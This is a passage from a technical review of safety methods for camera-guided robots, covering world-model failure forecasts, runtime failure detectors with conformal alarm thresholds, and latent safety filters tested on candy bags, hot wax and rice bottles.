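| Ordinary world model | 79 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 59 | 0% |
| Gemma 7B | 81 | 62% |

The ordinary world model predicted "safe" every time but had a respectable F1 score. GPT-3.5 missed no failures in this setting but rejected many safe runs. Gemma, a small language model from Google, had the best F1 score but missed most failures. Two networks trained on the objects' positions had F1 scores of 0 on the lander in every setting, so they are not useful baselines there.

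The language models did worse on the cart pole. With eight input frames, a pole that started near upright and a horizon of 30 steps, both language models labelled every unsafe case safe, while one of the trained networks mislabelled 14% of them. At 10 steps, the false-safe rate was 5% for the ordinary world model, 25% for GPT-3.5 and 66% for Gemma. Mao and colleagues describe their approach as better than ordinary world models and comparable to trained networks. This is true for some settings and measures, but not for false-safe rates on the cart pole.

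Both language models are far weaker than those available in 2026, so the scores may be a poor guide to what the method could do now. The testbeds are a more lasting limitation. Both games show the scene from the side with a fixed camera, so an object's position in the image is also its position in the world. With a camera mounted on a car, someone would have to supply the geometry that connects the two.

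### What the forecasts leave out

Mao and colleagues limit their claims to dangers that a camera can show. That condition is strict, because a danger may become visible only when it is too late to prevent harm. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a robot pouring rice from a bottle. A world model that used only camera images could represent a spill after it happened, but beforehand it often gave a lower probability of failure than a model with additional sensors, even for pours that did end in a spill. Calibrating the threshold for intervening made the robot safer but also pessimistic, because the model still couldn't predict which pours would spill.

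Each forecast also covers only a single future moment, so an engineer can't combine forecasts for each moment of a trip to get the probability that the whole trip is safe. If a car has a 99% chance of being on the track at each of the next 60 frames, its chance of staying on throughout could be anywhere from 40% to 99%, depending on how often failures occur in the same runs. Mao and colleagues tried forecasting the time until the first violation, which would answer the question directly, but those networks performed poorly. They suggest extending the method to requirements over time, such as "slow down before every crossing".

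The third limit named is the need for labels. The hours of manual labelling for the Donkey Car were manageable, and automatic labelling can reduce them. In the 2026 Donkey Car study, an overhead camera tracked a coloured marker on the car, so nobody had to label each image by hand. *WAtcher* (2026) automates risk labelling for robot arms. Its forecaster predicts the frames that would follow a proposed series of movements and gives each movement a risk score, though it uses the robot's own state as well as images. Even with automatic labels, training requires examples of failure, and on a physical robot someone has to let those failures happen.

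## Detecting failures while the robot runs

Unlike forecasters, many failure detectors do not need recorded failures for training. A detector computes a score from the current images, the planned movements or the controller's internal activity. It raises an alarm when the score gets too high, without predicting where the robot will be.

Recent work on detecting failures during a run mostly concerns robot arms trained by imitation. Their controllers usually read the arm's joint positions as well as images, so they are not strictly image-controlled, but they also handle objects that nobody has equations for, such as crumpled towels. In this work, a run fails if the robot does not complete its task in the allotted time. A run can therefore fail because the arm froze harmlessly above the table, and may count as successful even if the arm bumped into someone's hand before folding the towel. The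 detection rate for such failures is thus only indirect evidence about a safety property.

### What the detectors measure

One group of scores measures how unfamiliar, or out of distribution, the current image is. An example is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. This error is low for images like those in the training data and high for others. For another score, the engineer encodes the images from successful runs as vectors, groups the vectors into clusters, and measures the distance from the current image's vector to the nearest cluster centre.

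Other scores require training an extra network. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) starts with a network whose weights are random and never change, and trains a second network to copy its outputs on images from successful runs. The score is the gap between the two networks' outputs, which is small for images like those from the successful runs and large for others. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a known spread. An observation's score is its squared distance from the centre of that noise, which tends to be large when the observation is unfamiliar.

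A monitor can also use the robot's planned movements to detect failures. Many controllers plan a short series of movements, carry out the first part and plan again, so successive plans overlap. If a plan has 16 steps and the robot executes 8, the last 8 steps of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. To compute a score called STAC, the monitor samples many plans each time the controller plans, 256 in Xu and colleagues' tests, and measures how much the overlapping parts differ.

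STAC can also raise a false alarm when the robot makes a harmless decision. Suppose the robot can pass an obstacle on either side. At first half of the plans go left and half go right, and a moment later they all go left, so the overlapping parts of the earlier and later plans differ a lot. Römer and colleagues therefore measure the entropy of the plans at each moment separately, which is low when the plans fall into a few clear groups. An even split between left and right has an entropy of 1 bit, whereas an even spread over eight directions has 3 bits.

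The controller's internal activations are a third source. *SAFE* (2025) uses the activations of vision-language-action models, which are large controllers that follow written instructions. In one version, a small network reads the last layer's activations and outputs a number between 0 and 1 at each step, and the running total is the failure score. This takes less than a millisecond, while drawing ten plans instead of one makes the two controllers timed in the study 1.5 and 2.2 times slower. However, the small network needs both failed and successful runs for training. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) also names individual features of the activations, so an operator could see what an alarm is about. A feature gets a name only if the named concept is present in at least 90% of the frames where the feature is active.

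### Setting the threshold from successful runs

Even a detector trained on failures can have its alarm threshold set using only successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets the threshold to the highest score seen in 19 successful runs of a task. This is conformal prediction on each run's peak score with a 5% error level, so a new successful run that is exchangeable with the 19 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever exceeding the threshold. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states the same kind of guarantee for STAC.

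The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. A detector that outputs random numbers would also satisfy it, yet catch about 5% of failures. Römer and colleagues say that their bound applies to successful runs, and that bounding missed failures would require failure data.

With so few runs, the false-alarm rate also depends heavily on luck. For about 14% of possible sets of 19 runs, more than 10% of later successful runs would set off the alarm. Xu and colleagues aimed for a 5% false-alarm rate on their physical robot, using a threshold that follows the average score of successful runs, plus a margin. They based the margin on only 12 to 23 runs, depending on the setting. With 12 runs, the lowest false-alarm rate that the counting argument can guarantee is 1 in 13, or 7.7%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) sets its threshold similarly and describes its error level as approximate because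 it omits the small-sample correction.

Römer and colleagues point out another weakness of a threshold that changes over time, which is that it relies on successful runs following roughly the same schedule. A robot that grasps an object only on the second attempt is behind schedule and may set off an alarm, although it will still finish.

Exchangeability is also doubtful once the robot is in regular use. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes in the environment, changes in operator behavior, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons the guarantee does not strictly hold. It also does not strictly hold for new tasks. In three of *SAFE*'s five test settings, including the physical arm, the false alarm rate on new tasks exceeded the chosen level.

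### Results on physical robots

Three studies from 2025 tested detectors on Franka arms, a common research model, and on a wheeled robot with one arm.

| Study | Robot and task | Runs | Result | Average time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | two Franka arms; folding a towel, cleaning up a spill | 17–30 successes for the threshold, 20–50 tests per setting | balanced accuracy about 74% | for most scores, well before a successful run would end |
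| *SAFE* | one Franka arm; 13 tasks such as closing a drawer | 30 successes and 30 failures per task | ranking score 87 on familiar tasks, 64 on new ones | compared with human labels in simulation |
| Römer and colleagues | one Franka arm; folding a rope into a pretzel | 10 successes for the threshold, 20 tests | 100% of failures detected, false alarms in 30% of good runs | after 33% of the maximum run length |
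| Römer and colleagues | wheeled robot; pushing a chair under a table | 10 successes for the threshold, 20 tests | 100% of failures detected, false alarms in 7% of good runs | after 27% of the maximum run length |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of good runs that don't. Raising alarms at random gives 50%. A detector that catches 90% of failed runs but raises false alarms on 42% of good runs would score 74%, and so would one that catches 55% with false alarms on 7%. The 74% also averages the best score in each setting, picked after the results were known, so an engineer who has to choose a score beforehand should expect lower accuracy.

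The ranking score is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one, so random guessing would score 50. The *SAFE* detector averaged 78 on new tasks in simulation but only 64 on new tasks with the physical arm, where it is of little use. The study suggests that failures in the physical tasks were too varied to produce a common pattern in the activations.

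Römer and colleagues' perfect detection rates come from only 10 failed pretzels and about 7 failed chair pushes. A detector that misses a quarter of all pretzel failures would still catch 10 out of 10 about 6% of the time. They also chose the type of threshold and the time window for averaging scores based on performance on the test tasks, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

Each of the three papers finds its own method the best overall. When Römer and colleagues tested Xu and colleagues' noise-based score on the pretzel task, it caught 54% of the failures and raised false alarms in 24% of good runs. In *SAFE*'s tests on the physical arm, an adapted version of that method had a ranking score of 52 on new tasks. Part of the difference may come from the tasks or the adaptation, but a detector's published accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on another robot.

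The threshold with the best overall results in Römer and colleagues' study has no false-alarm guarantee. They compared it with two that do, on the two physical tasks and three simulated ones:

| Threshold | Guarantee | Failures detected | False alarms in good runs | Average alarm time, share of maximum run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| set separately for each moment | no | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| curve calibrated on whole runs | yes | 72% | 16% | 47% |
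| constant | yes | 59% | 13% | 45% |

Even the thresholds with a guarantee produced false alarms more often than the chosen levels, which ranged from 1% to 10%. Many test runs used deliberately changed conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

These alarm times don't measure warning time, the interval between the alarm and the failure. Römer and colleagues count from the start of the run, so an alarm at step 23 of 70 is useful if the rope goes wrong at step 40 but too late if it went wrong at step 10. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) adds that a detector can have an early average alarm time without being useful, for example by flagging every run immediately.

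Measuring the warning time requires a label for the moment of failure. For *SAFE*'s simulated runs, people marked when they would have taken over, and the detector often raised its alarm earlier. In one simulated benchmark, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot has hardly moved by then, so the detector is probably recognizing difficult tasks or starting scenes. The surgical study instead measures the delay after a labelled onset and counts only alarms from that moment on. *FailureSpot* (2026) labels the first clear deviation from the task and the moment of any recovery. If a run is labelled only by its outcome, an alarm during a mistake that the robot later corrects counts as false.

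### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

Xu and colleagues' test runs show that unfamiliar conditions are only loosely connected to failure. They started some towel runs with a crumpled towel and a blue spatula next to it, and used a green towel in some spill runs, although the training data had only white and grey ones. The robot still succeeded in 52% to 76% of these runs, depending on the task and controller. Detectors with thresholds set from familiar runs sometimes flagged nearly all of these unfamiliar runs. In Römer and colleagues' tests, the score based on distance to clusters flagged every chair run, including the successful ones.

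Xu and colleagues respond that many of the successful runs the detector flagged were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. That may be right, but relabelling runs because the detector flagged them would make the test circular. They also tried setting thresholds from successful runs under the new conditions. This generally helped, but someone first has to notice that conditions have changed and collect those runs.

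Controllers can fail even under familiar conditions. With the usual towels, one of the controllers failed in 18% of the spill runs. In a simulated block-stacking task, 40% of the runs under familiar conditions failed. Some tasks need more precision than the controller has, and because these controllers choose their movements partly at random, a bad choice can make a run fail even if it started normally. In several of Xu and colleagues' examples, the score jumped when the object slipped out of the gripper, so the unfamiliar image resulted from the failure and gave no advance warning.

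Römer and colleagues reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only when two signals occur together, an unfamiliar image and scattered plans. With the threshold set separately for each moment, an alarm on either signal caught every failure but flagged 95% of the good runs. Requiring both signals lowered that to 35% and still caught 91% of the failures. If each threshold comes with a false-alarm guarantee, the guarantee still holds when both signals are required, because the two warnings can't occur together more often than either one occurs.

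### How often an alarm is right

In the pretzel tests half of the runs failed, which is far more than anyone would accept from a working robot. Suppose that 1% of runs fail, and that a detector catches 90% of failures and gives false alarms in 5% of good runs. Out of 10,000 runs:

- 100 fail, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 succeed, and the detector flags 495 of them.

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. If half of the runs failed, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The pretzel detector caught every failure and raised false alarms on 30% of successful runs. At those rates, only about 3% of alarms would be correct if 1% of runs failed.

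The detector still provides information, because the chance of failure is 1% across all runs, 15% in runs with an alarm and 0.1% in runs without one. Whether that is good enough depends on how disruptive an interruption is. Römer and colleagues contrast surgery, where an early warning may justify many false alarms, with a warehouse, where a misplaced parcel does little harm and a person has to check every alarm.

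For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would have to keep its 90% detection rate while raising false alarms in only 0.9% of successful runs. Guaranteeing that false alarm rate requires setting the threshold from at least 109 successful runs, and the detector also misses more failures when the threshold is higher.

### What an alarm is worth without a safe fallback

*SAFE* names three responses to an alarm: stopping, backtracking and asking for help. Stopping is nearly always safe for a robot arm above a table, but a drone that stops its rotors in mid-air will fall, and a car that stops in the fast lane creates a new danger. A racing car that is already sliding may have no good option left.

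An alarm reduces harm only if the fallback is safer than carrying on. In the example above, ignoring all 585 alarms leads to 90 failures. If the fallback fails 20% of the time, and its failures are equally harmful, using it after every alarm leads to 117 failures. To reduce harm, the fallback must fail less than about 15% of the time, which is the share of alarms that are correct. A detector with a higher share of correct alarms can therefore justify a riskier fallback.

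The alarm must also come early enough for the fallback to work. The braking car in Geng and colleagues' example, travelling at 6.4 units per second with weak brakes, needs about 2.8 units to stop. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* raises an alarm only after three consecutive frames above the threshold, to suppress brief spikes. At ten frames per second, the car would travel another 1.3 units while waiting for the second and third frames, so the first high score has to come at least 4.1 units before the obstacle. If the first high score always came 3 units before the obstacle, the detector could catch every failure but would still raise the alarm too late for this car to stop.

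If a robot has no fallback, an alarm during a run can't help it in that run, though it can still warn bystanders or lead an operator to cancel the next one. An alarm before the start can help, because not starting is usually safe. Early alarms like those in *SAFE*'s simulated benchmark are therefore more valuable for a drone than for a robot arm.

A fallback can also fail for the same reason as the controller. If low sun blinds the camera, a backup controller that steers by the same camera is no safer, but braking in a straight line or steering by a distance sensor doesn't depend on the image.

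## Robot experiments with safety filters on learned world models

Engineers usually design by hand the fallback that follows an alarm. A latent safety filter uses a world model to learn both the alarm and the fallback. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built the filter that most of the later work draws on, in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, and tested it on a robot arm handling an open bag of candy. Most of the robots in these experiments, like the arms used to test failure detectors, use readings of their own position as well as camera images.

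### How the filter is built

The filter has four learned parts:

1. An encoder turns the current images into a latent state z.
2. A latent dynamics model predicts the next latent state z′ from z and a command a.
3. A failure classifier gives z a score r, which is positive if the state looks safe and negative if it looks like a failure. Its training labels come from people who mark the images in which, for example, candy lies on the table.
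4. A value function Q(z, a) estimates the lowest score the robot will reach if it issues command a now and then does all it can to avoid failure.

The classifier alone would react too late, because a spill can become unavoidable before any candy is visible outside the bag. The value function looks ahead by means of a recursion:

Q(z, a) = min( r, max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) )

The maximum is the best result still available from the next state. The minimum keeps the worst moment of the run, so a spill still counts even if the run ends well.

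Suppose the classifier gives 1 to every state without a spill and −1 to every state with one. A robot holds the bag by its closed end and can either lift it slowly or yank it. Just after a yank, the candy is still inside, so r = 1, but the candy is sliding towards the opening and every further command ends in a spill. The best value from that state is therefore min(1, −1) = −1, so Q is −1 for the yank, while it stays at 1 for the slow lift.

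When the robot runs, the filter passes on the proposed command if its Q is above a threshold ε. Otherwise it issues the command with the highest Q. In theory ε could be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.3 on the robot arm to allow for errors. They also tested a simulated task in which an arm lifts a green block from between two red ones. In one failed run, the value function marked the run as lost at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen over.

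For a state of two or three numbers, a computer can solve the recursion on a grid. A latent state has hundreds of numbers or more, so engineers approximate the solution with reinforcement learning inside the world model. They start from a logged image, let the world model predict the results of various commands for 16 or 25 steps, and train one network to estimate Q and another to choose the safest command. The robot doesn't have to spill anything during this stage, although the world model needs some spills in its training data. The filter loses its formal guarantee because of the approximation. Even an exact solution would be safe only according to the world model and the classifier, which can both be wrong, and the approximate value function adds its own errors.

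The loss of accuracy can be measured on a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle, because the states that are unsafe can be computed exactly. The filter received images and the car's heading, and misclassified 1.4% of the unsafe states as safe. A filter trained in the same way on the car's true position misclassified 5% of them. From 250 starting states in which a perfect controller could still avoid the obstacle, the image-based safety policy avoided it in 240 and the position-based policy in 246. Using images therefore reduced performance little in this test, for which the world model had learned from 2,000 random drives that covered the small arena well.

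### The candy bag

Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs of the physical arm with a bag of Skittles. Of these, 1,000 were random movements, 150 were careful lifts and 150 were lifts that spilled candy. People labelled the images.

To test the filter on a bad controller, the researchers trained one on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. With an open bag, this controller spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four runs lost a single piece, and the fourth lost 24% of the bag's contents. The filter did not interfere with a second controller, trained on good demonstrations, which dropped one piece in 15 runs with or without it. The improvement for the bad controller is probably real, but 15 runs are too few to estimate its size precisely, since 4 spills in 15 is compatible with a spill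 rate anywhere from 8% to 55%.

The researchers then replayed a recorded unsafe lift with other bags. The filter prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from the familiar red one on a black cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. With one of them, it began to override the lift before any candy fell, but could not prevent the spill. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognizes the new bags as similar objects, but the dynamics model predicts their motion wrongly because it was trained on only one kind of bag.

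### Smoother corrections and constraints chosen at run time

A filter that switches between the controller's command and the safest one can keep the robot from ever finishing its task. If the controller keeps trying to lift the bag badly, the filter keeps stopping it, and the bag stays on the table. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, replace the switch with a gradual limit. If a* is the safest command available, the executed command a must satisfy

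Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α · ( Q(z, a*) − ε )

The right-hand side depends on how far the robot is from the threshold. With α = 0.85 and a safest command that is 0.40 above the threshold, any command at least 0.34 above it is acceptable. If the safest command is only 0.04 above the threshold, the others must be at least 0.034 above it, so a command may reduce the safety margin by less as the robot gets closer to danger. The filter picks the acceptable command closest to the one the controller proposed, out of thousands sampled.

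This rule works poorly with an ordinary latent filter. The filter's classifier learns from yes-or-no labels, so its score jumps at the border between safe and failed states and hardly changes elsewhere. Most commands then get nearly the same value until the robot is close to failure. A training penalty that makes the score change gradually fixes this without additional labels. The value function also has to be trained on the controller's own commands, because one trained only on cautious commands is inaccurate for the commands it will have to evaluate.

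The robot attempted to lift the candy bag 60 times with each method. Without a filter, it spilled candy in 62% of runs and lifted the bag safely in the other 38%. With the switching filter, it never spilled candy, but it still succeeded in only 38% of runs and got stuck in the rest. With the smooth filter, it also never spilled candy, and it succeeded in 80% of runs. The true spill rate with either filter could still be as high as 5%, since each was tested in only 60 runs. Neither filter has a formal guarantee.

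These filters use a fixed definition of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user supply an image of what must not happen, such as objects swept into a certain part of a table. A state counts as a failure if its latent state, after a further learned transformation, is too similar to that of the image. During training, random images from the log serve as the forbidden image, so a new constraint does not require retraining.

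Conformal prediction sets the similarity threshold using pairs of states labelled as similar, so that at least a chosen share of such pairs pass the test. The filter then applies this threshold to the value function. The calibration does not cover the value function's errors, which Agrawal and colleagues assume are small. They report that the filter performs about as well as one trained for a single constraint.

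### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

Gaps in the training data can make a filter too cautious or too permissive. In one simulated test by Nakamura and colleagues, the world model had learned only from cars that went straight or turned left, so the filter classified states as lost if the car could escape only by turning right. Missing examples of failure can make a filter too permissive. In a similar simulation, a world model had no data on cars entering one of two forbidden areas. Its predicted images of such a run showed the car jumping from the edge of the area to a safe place, so a filter built on this model would classify the route as safe.

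Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions differ. They subtract the spread that the individual networks predict from noise in the process itself, since randomness alone does not make a situation unfamiliar. If the remaining spread exceeds a threshold, the recursion treats the step as a failure. The filter therefore learns to steer away from unfamiliar situations before reaching them, whereas a detector only reports them.

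Conformal prediction sets the threshold from logged runs. As with the failure detectors, the guarantee limits how often familiar runs exceed the threshold, but not how often the filter misses a danger. On a simulated car, the calibrated filter recognized 95% of the unsafe states, but raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

Seo and colleagues also simulated an arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Without a filter, 41% of 1,000 runs failed. An ordinary latent filter reduced this to 30%, and the new one to 20%. The new filter intervened in about 38% of the steps, compared with 7% for the ordinary one, and left 8% of the runs unfinished, compared with 1%. On a physical arm playing Jenga, they replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had toppled the tower, and the new filter again prevented more failures than the ordinary one.

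They point out that a model can also be wrong in familiar situations. One reason is that the camera may never have shown the quantity that matters, in which case more runs of the same kind would provide no information about it.

### Hot wax and a bottle of rice

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy distinguish two ways this happens. An estimation gap exists if the observations don't show whether the robot is violating the constraint now. A prediction gap exists if the observations show a failure once it has occurred but can't be used to predict it reliably. They built one physical experiment for each gap.

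To test the estimation gap, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the wax had to stay at or below 72°C. Two world models were trained on 180 runs in which a person made the arm raise and lower the pan. One model received images from a colour camera, and the other received infrared images as well. Each had its own latent safety filter. The controller left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it before the wax overheated. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter failed to prevent overheating in 17 of its 20 trials.

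The colour-only filter tended to intervene earlier than the other filter, but it still failed because its learned fallback usually left the pan where it was. In a held-out run where the arm lifted the pan, the colour-only filter's world model wrongly predicted that lifting would lead to a violation.

A simulation by Kim and colleagues shows how such a fallback can arise. A vehicle stands on a hot spot and must leave before it overheats, but the colour images show scorching only after it has left. The learned safety policy stopped the vehicle on the hot spot, where no image ever shows a failure, and the vehicle overheated. With infrared images, the policy drove it off in time. Wax is a milder case than the hidden growing quantity for which no certificate exists, because wax eventually looks melted, but by then the filter may have learned the wrong response.

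In the experiment on the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. More than five spilled grains counted as a failure. A colour camera shows spilled rice clearly, but it cannot show whether the bottle contains any. One world model used only the colour camera, and the other also used a touch sensor on the gripper's finger. Both learned from 650 runs, half of them with an empty bottle.

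This experiment used a simpler filter, called model-predictive shielding, which has no value function. The controller plans a sequence of 16 movements, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the failure classifier gives each state a probability of failure. If the highest probability reaches a threshold, the robot switches to a fallback prepared in advance, which here was to hold still.

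The researchers first switched the shield off and let the arm tilt a filled bottle 50 times. For more than half of the movement sequences that caused a spill, the colour-only model had given a failure probability below 0.2. With the touch sensor, this happened only once.

### Measuring what an observation reveals

An engineer would like to find such gaps before the wax burns. For estimation gaps, Kim and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much an observation X reduces the uncertainty about the safety label Y:

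I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, the uncertainty before the observation is known, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing their difference by H(Y) gives a number from 0, when the observation provides no information about safety, to 1, when it determines the label. To estimate this number, the researchers train a linear classifier on the encoded observation, calibrate its probabilities, and use its average error (the cross-entropy) in place of H(Y | X).

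| Task and sensor | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 0.221 | 87.0% | 62.6% |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| Rice, colour camera | 0.962 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| Rice, touch sensor | 0.221 | 83.8% | 68.7% |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 99.5% | 98.8% |

The colour camera is weak for wax, but its plain accuracy looks acceptable because failures are rare. In the study's tests of wax predictions, about 10% of the cases were unsafe. A classifier that always answers "safe" would therefore be right about 90% of the time, although it would remove none of the uncertainty about whether a case is safe. Its balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, would be 50%. Balanced accuracy also shows the colour camera's weakness, though less clearly than mutual information does.

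The estimate is a lower bound, because it depends on what a linear classifier can extract from one encoder's output. A low value therefore does not prove that the images lack the information, since a better encoder might give a higher value. The wax estimate also rests on very little data, because the researchers had 40 runs and used only a tenth of them, about four, for the final evaluation.

In the rice experiment, the first diagnostic detects no problem because the colour camera removes 96% of the uncertainty about whether rice has spilled. Detecting prediction gaps requires a second diagnostic, which gives the world model three moments of a logged run, has it predict the next 16 steps from the commands alone, and compares the predicted safety labels with the real ones.

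For wax, the colour-only model got 83% of the cases right on this test, compared with 98% for the model with infrared. For rice, both models scored about 98%. When they disagreed, the model with the touch sensor was right about three times as often as the other, but the overall scores imply that such cases made up only about 1% of the data.

The rice test shows the same problem with plain accuracy. Most of a logged run is easy to forecast, because the bottle is upright or the rice is already on the plate. The difficult part is just before a spill, in the few moments a safety filter is meant for. A verifier looking for a prediction gap should score those moments separately, as the researchers did in the 50 physical trials.

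### Remedies, and their cost in caution

The obvious way to close an estimation gap is to put the missing sensor on the robot. Kim and colleagues also tried using the infrared camera only during training. Their third world model receives colour images but is trained to reproduce both colour and infrared images.

| Sensors in use | Images reproduced in training | Pan lifted, of 20 trials | Infrared brightness at intervention (limit 0.75) |
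|---|---|---|---|
| colour | colour | 3 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| colour and infrared | both | 20 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |
| colour | both | 20 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

The third filter lifted the pan every time. Its encoder removed only 15% of the uncertainty about the current label, no better than the ordinary colour encoder, as expected with the same input. However, the filter predicted the effects of commands better. It had learned that lifting the pan lowers the risk, even though it could not determine how hot the wax was at the time.

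The third filter's drawback is that it acts early and at irregular moments. If brightness rises evenly with temperature over the infrared camera's range of 57 to 77°C, the filter with both sensors intervened at about 71°C on average, while the third filter intervened at about 67°C, with a much wider spread. For a cook who needs the wax at 70°C, the third filter would often end the job too soon.

To address the prediction gap, the researchers adjusted the shield's threshold and left the world model unchanged. They took the model's predicted failure probability just before each of the 50 recorded spills and chose a threshold that would miss at most 12% of new spills, provided that these are exchangeable with the recorded ones. With 50 spills, that threshold is the sixth lowest probability. It was 0.24 for the model with the touch sensor and 0.02 for the colour-only model, so a robot using the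 colour-only model has to stop whenever the predicted probability of failure reaches 2%.

With these thresholds, both shields allowed a pour in 7 of 50 runs (14%) with a filled bottle, close to the target. But when the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the shield with the touch sensor allowed the movement in 60% of runs, while the colour-only shield allowed it in 18%.

The colour-only shield thus allowed 14% of the dangerous pours and 18% of the harmless ones. Allowing a random 14% of all pours would have worked almost as well. A miss rate of 12% is also high for a safety device, and lowering it to 1% would require at least 99 recorded spills and would make the shield refuse even more pours.

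### How many safe actions must a filter refuse?

Any calibrated filter can reach its target for missed dangers if it refuses enough actions, so it is more useful to compare encoders by how many safe actions a filter must refuse when using them. The fiber defect measures this kind of loss using true states, which are usually unavailable. The overlap, which Mootz and colleagues define in their study of a ball in a maze, requires only logged actions labelled safe or unsafe by their outcome.

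They sort the latent states into groups of similar ones and do the same with the actions. A cell is one group of latent states combined with one group of actions. The overlap is the share of safe logged actions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe action. For example, suppose a log contains 100 safe and 20 unsafe actions in four cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
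| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |
| D | 0 | 10 |

Cells B and C contain both safe and unsafe actions, so the overlap is (30 + 20) / 100 = 50%. A coarse filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse B, C and D to avoid accepting any logged unsafe action, and it then refuses 50 safe actions. Accepting any of the safe actions in B or C would mean accepting the unsafe ones in the same cell. This proves that the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions such a filter must refuse.

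If a better encoder moved 28 of the 30 safe actions in cell B to a separate cell with no unsafe actions, the overlap would fall to 22%. The measure is also very sensitive, since a single unsafe action or a single wrong label in B is enough to make all 30 safe actions there count toward the overlap.

The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. For any encoder, it would be zero if every logged action had its own cell and 100% if all of them shared one. For the best encoder in the study, the overlap was about 53% with 50 groups of latent states, 45% with 100 and 37% with 200. The overlap is therefore useful only for comparing encoders on the same data with the same number of cells. Real filters can also distinguish actions within a cell, so the overlap does not limit them directly.

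### Where the safety labels enter the training

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs in the simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal past a randomly placed block. The first design trains the world model without safety labels and uses the labels only to train a classifier on its latent state. The second also uses the labels to train the world model. The third keeps the world model trained without labels and uses the labels to train a separate encoder for the filter. In all three, conformal prediction sets the filter's threshold so that it accepts at most 2% of unsafe actions, and the ball brakes whenever the filter rejects an action.

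| Measure | Classifier on the world model | Labels in the world model's training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, 100 groups of latent states | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted when the block is the danger | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
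| Runs ending in contact with a wall | 1% | 0% | 6% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 37% of its runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The filter with the separate encoder therefore prevented most of the collisions without lowering the share of goals reached. The other two filters stopped the ball so often that it made little progress in most runs.

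The first two filters meet their guarantee for unsafe actions as a whole, but they miss a much larger share of the dangers that come from the block. Most dangers in the maze come from the walls, which a filter can avoid if it has the ball's position. The 2% is an average over both kinds of danger, so the good results with the walls hide the poor results with the block.

Adding the labels to the world model's training helped little. When the researchers moved the block and left everything else the same, this model's latent state changed by about 1% of the typical distance between different scenes, compared with 88% for the separate encoder. The researchers did not establish why. The label is a single yes or no per action, so it may have little influence on training compared with the much larger task of predicting the next latent state.

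The choice of encoder matters most when the safety target is strict. If the filter may accept 20% of unsafe actions, all three designs reject about 4% of safe ones. If it may accept only 0.2%, the design with a separate encoder rejects 28% of safe actions, and the other two reject about 65%.

Besides preserving the relevant information, an encoder can evidently make it easier to use. At the 2% target, the same type of classifier refused 26% of the safe actions when given the exact positions of the ball and the block, but 16% when given the separate encoder's latent state.

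The comparison comes from one simulated maze and one world model, and only 109 runs had a goal that the ball could reach. Braking is also an ideal fallback in this task, because the ball comes to rest and stays safe. In the planner test, the separate encoder's filter used a different classifier from the other two filters, one trained together with the encoder. This classifier refused 19% of the safe logged actions instead of 16%.

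The 2% limit applies only to the random actions in the logs. A planner proposes actions that lead towards the goal, and these may bring the ball close to the block more often than random ones. Mootz and colleagues leave a limit for planned actions to future work.

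## Planning with calibrated bounds on model error

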